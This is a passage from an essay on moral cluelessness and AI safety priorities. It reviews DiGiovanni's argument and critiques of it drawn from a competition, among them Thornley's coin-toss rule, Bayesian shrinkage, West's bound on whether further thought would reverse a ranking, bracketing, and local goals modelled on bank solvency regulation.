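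DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this criticism, but answers that the ends of the ranges are vague. If nobody can say whether the best case is further from zero than the worst case, nobody can locate the midpoint. Vinding thinks the arguments for some strategies, such as building capacity, are strong enough to overcome this vagueness, partly because capacity lets people act on considerations they discover later. So even if the maximality rule is wrong, the two still disagree about how much anyone knows.

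The first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who accepts the framework but finds some preferences that it still supports. Suppose one action saves 100 lives only if a claim is true, another saves 100 only if it is false, and a third saves one life for sure. Nobody has any idea whether the claim is true. Under every probability distribution, tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives on average, which is better than saving one for sure.

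Thornley concludes that people should take only actions that are best under at least one distribution. According to Aldred and Tremlett, another judge, Jesse Clifton, calls this a very thin form of support. Working for a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable view and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause. Thornley's rule can eliminate some poor choices, but it may leave an altruist free to do either.

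### Ignoring unawareness on purpose

An impartial altruist can ignore the argument, because they lose nothing by doing so if it is right and are correct to do so if it is wrong. One competition entrant developed this idea into a theory of how to choose starting assumptions.

A gambler draws 99 balls from a box of 100, and all of them are red. If the gambler started by assuming that simple patterns are likelier, they should be almost certain that the last ball is red. Had they treated every arrangement of colours as equally likely, they should still put the chance at 50 percent, however many balls came out red. Logic alone doesn't establish either assumption, but the gambler might reasonably adopt the first because it is the only one of the two that lets them learn from the draws.

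Similarly, an altruist could start by assuming that most pairs of actions differ only modestly in their total effects. Let σ be the typical size of that difference and s the margin of error of some new evidence. With bell-shaped distributions centred on zero:

revised estimate = effect suggested by the evidence × σ² / (σ² + s²)

If σ is 1, a speculative argument for a benefit of 1,000, with a margin of error of 1,000, raises the estimate by 0.001. A careful trial that finds a benefit of 5, with a margin of error of 1, raises it by 2.5. If σ is 1,000, the speculative argument raises the estimate by 500 and the trial raises it by only 5. An altruist who chooses the small σ can act on the trial and largely ignore distant speculation.

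DiGiovanni rejects the idea that we lose nothing by ignoring the argument. He argues that an action's expected effect is indeterminate rather than zero, and that other values could guide the choice instead. It is also unclear what ignoring the argument would mean in practice, since some people would then work on present-day poverty and others would try to weigh as many exotic possibilities as they could.

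Choosing a small σ does settle that last question, but it reduces speculative benefits as much as speculative harms. An altruist who uses it to dismiss the worry that AI control might ruin the distant future must also dismiss most of the hope that AI control will save trillions of future people. That leaves the benefit to people alive now or soon, as far as evidence supports it.

### Reasons that stand until somebody defeats them

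People rarely justify a choice by adding up all its consequences. A donor prefers a malaria charity with good evidence behind it to an untested charity because a specific reason favours it and nobody has offered an equally weighty reason against it. One entrant argued that this is enough to justify the choice. The donor may be wrong, but the choice is not arbitrary. Astronomers likewise expect the sun to rise tomorrow without surveying every unknown process that might prevent it.

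*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares DiGiovanni's worry to scepticism about whether the external world exists. Someone who believed only what they could prove to a sceptic would believe almost nothing. On this view, we should trust our belief that some actions are better than others more than any philosophical argument against it.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly see that an action has better total consequences. People have to judge this by weighing the consequences, and their intuitions about such a large and unfamiliar sum are unreliable. He agrees that people have some reasons to help, but says the balance of reasons is what matters. He also says his argument does not rest on the mere possibility of unknown objections, since he has argued that the unknown considerations are weighty and point both ways.

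The reply from specific reasons works better for some AI safety measures than for others. An online shop has a clear reason to limit its AI agent to £2,000 of refunds a day, and can easily compare it with the main reason against the limit, which is that some honest customers will have to wait. People have already identified serious reasons both for and against a pause in AI development, so its supporters have to show that their reasons are stronger and can't rely on a lack of objections.

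### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that people often fail to notice a consideration because they haven't finished thinking, and that they can estimate how much their minds would change if they thought further. Suppose a campaigner persuades people to eat less beef. The campaigner knows that some of them will eat chicken instead, and that producing the same calories from chickens takes more days of animal suffering. Putting these facts together might change the campaigner's assessment of the campaign from helpful to harmful, a sign flip that requires no new facts.

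Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another. Let R be the total squared movement that a person expects in that estimate if they keep thinking forever. West assumes that reasonable people can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower their estimate, since otherwise they would change it now. A standard theorem, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the probability that further thought would reverse the ranking:

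P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v is 10 and R is 25, the probability is at most 20 percent. If R is 400, it could be as high as 80 percent.

Chess players face a similar problem. A beginner may capture a pawn and miss a detail that makes the capture a blunder. The program Stockfish searches for longer if its choice of move keeps changing, and stops once the choice is stable. An altruist could likewise keep thinking until new considerations stop changing the answer.

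The method depends on estimating R. West assumes that people tend to think first of the considerations they would find most important, so later ones matter less and less. DiGiovanni sees the history of sign flips as evidence that more are coming, which would make R large. West replies that people should use this history to estimate R, and that the clearest sign flips came from missing facts rather than unfinished thinking.

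A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs have practised on enormous numbers of games like the ones they play, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West accepts some scepticism about estimates of R for this reason. West also acknowledges that the bound leaves out ignorance of facts, and much of what people don't know about advanced AI is factual. For example, a regulator can't work out by reflection alone how a system that nobody has built will behave.

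### Giving AI safety a goal like solvency

A bank regulator's job is to keep banks solvent, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a leverage limit's outcome robustness by showing that solvent banks will improve the universe. Implementation is also fairly easy to judge, because a bank with less leverage can survive a larger fall in the value of its assets. Side effects matter to this goal only if they threaten solvency, as when a bank swaps safe bonds for risky loans. The regulator can ignore more distant effects, such as the chance that sounder banks might lend more to AI companies and so change who settles the galaxy.

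A leverage limit therefore does not defeat DiGiovanni's argument. An impartial altruist would have as much trouble comparing a leverage limit with inaction as comparing AI control with inaction. Bank regulators avoid the problem because they have a local goal, one that covers a limited set of effects.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can make good judgments about local goals, even though there are always considerations they haven't thought of. He trusts those judgments if people understand well what affects the goal and have a record of success in similar cases. Some AI safety goals meet these conditions much better than others.

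| Goal | Understanding of what affects it | Record of success |
|---|---|---|
| A bank survives a 10 percent fall in its assets | Good | Many banks over many years |
| A shop loses at most £2,000 a day in refunds | Good, if the payment system enforces the limit | Long use of spending limits |
| No AI system kills 10,000 people before 2040 | Partial | None for the most advanced systems |
| The future goes as well as possible for everyone | Very poor | None |

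AI safety can adopt any of the first three kinds of goal, but choosing a local goal doesn't guarantee that a measure will work. If a safety technique makes companies careless and so leads to a disaster in 2035, it has failed by the standard in the third row. The effect of the shop's refund cap on its goal can be worked out almost by arithmetic, but the effect of a compute ceiling on deaths before 2040 is much harder to judge, even though it no longer requires comparing human and alien civilisations.

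Adopting a local goal means giving up the argument that AI safety matters above all because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The lives at stake in the near term could still justify a great deal. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI would kill all eight billion people within 20 years, a measure that reduced it to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 lives on average. But its supporters would have to compare it with medicine, food aid and other ways of saving lives in the same period, rather than assume it was better.

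Whoever sets the goal also has to decide which effects to leave out. A country that tried only to prevent disasters caused by its own AI companies could succeed by driving dangerous work abroad. The choice of end date causes a similar problem. A pause that prevented a disaster in 2035 but caused one in 2045 would meet a goal that ends in 2040 but not one that ends in 2050.

Philosophers have tried to find a principled boundary. Under a proposal called bracketing, people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. Under one version, which shared second prize in the competition, people should choose an action if it is better for someone and not clearly worse for anyone. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni's assessment that this approach is well motivated but may not guide real choices, since a donation to a malaria charity will probably be good for some people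 in the far future and bad for others.

He also objects that people can divide up the consequences in different ways. A donor could count the children she knows her donation will save from malaria and set aside all its other effects as unknown. She could equally count the one possible happy future she knows it makes less likely and set aside the rest. Bracketing favors donating under the first division and not donating under the second, so someone has to explain why the first is better.

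Most people need an answer to this argument, whatever they think about AI. A judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) points out that any plausible moral view will tell us to save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal, and that we need to explain why this does not bring cluelessness back in. *Should you go with your best guess?*, another essay by DiGiovanni, suggests that the trouble may come from the very ambitious aim of weighing all consequences impartially, rather than from the rule for choosing.

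In banking, legislators settle the boundary by telling a regulator what to protect. They could do the same for AI, for example by requiring developers to keep the risk of mass deaths among people alive today, in any country, below a stated level. They could defend that choice by appealing to a duty not to endanger other people without their consent, which doesn't depend on how the next million years turn out. An impartial altruist could support the law for the same reason, but could not claim to know that it makes the universe better.
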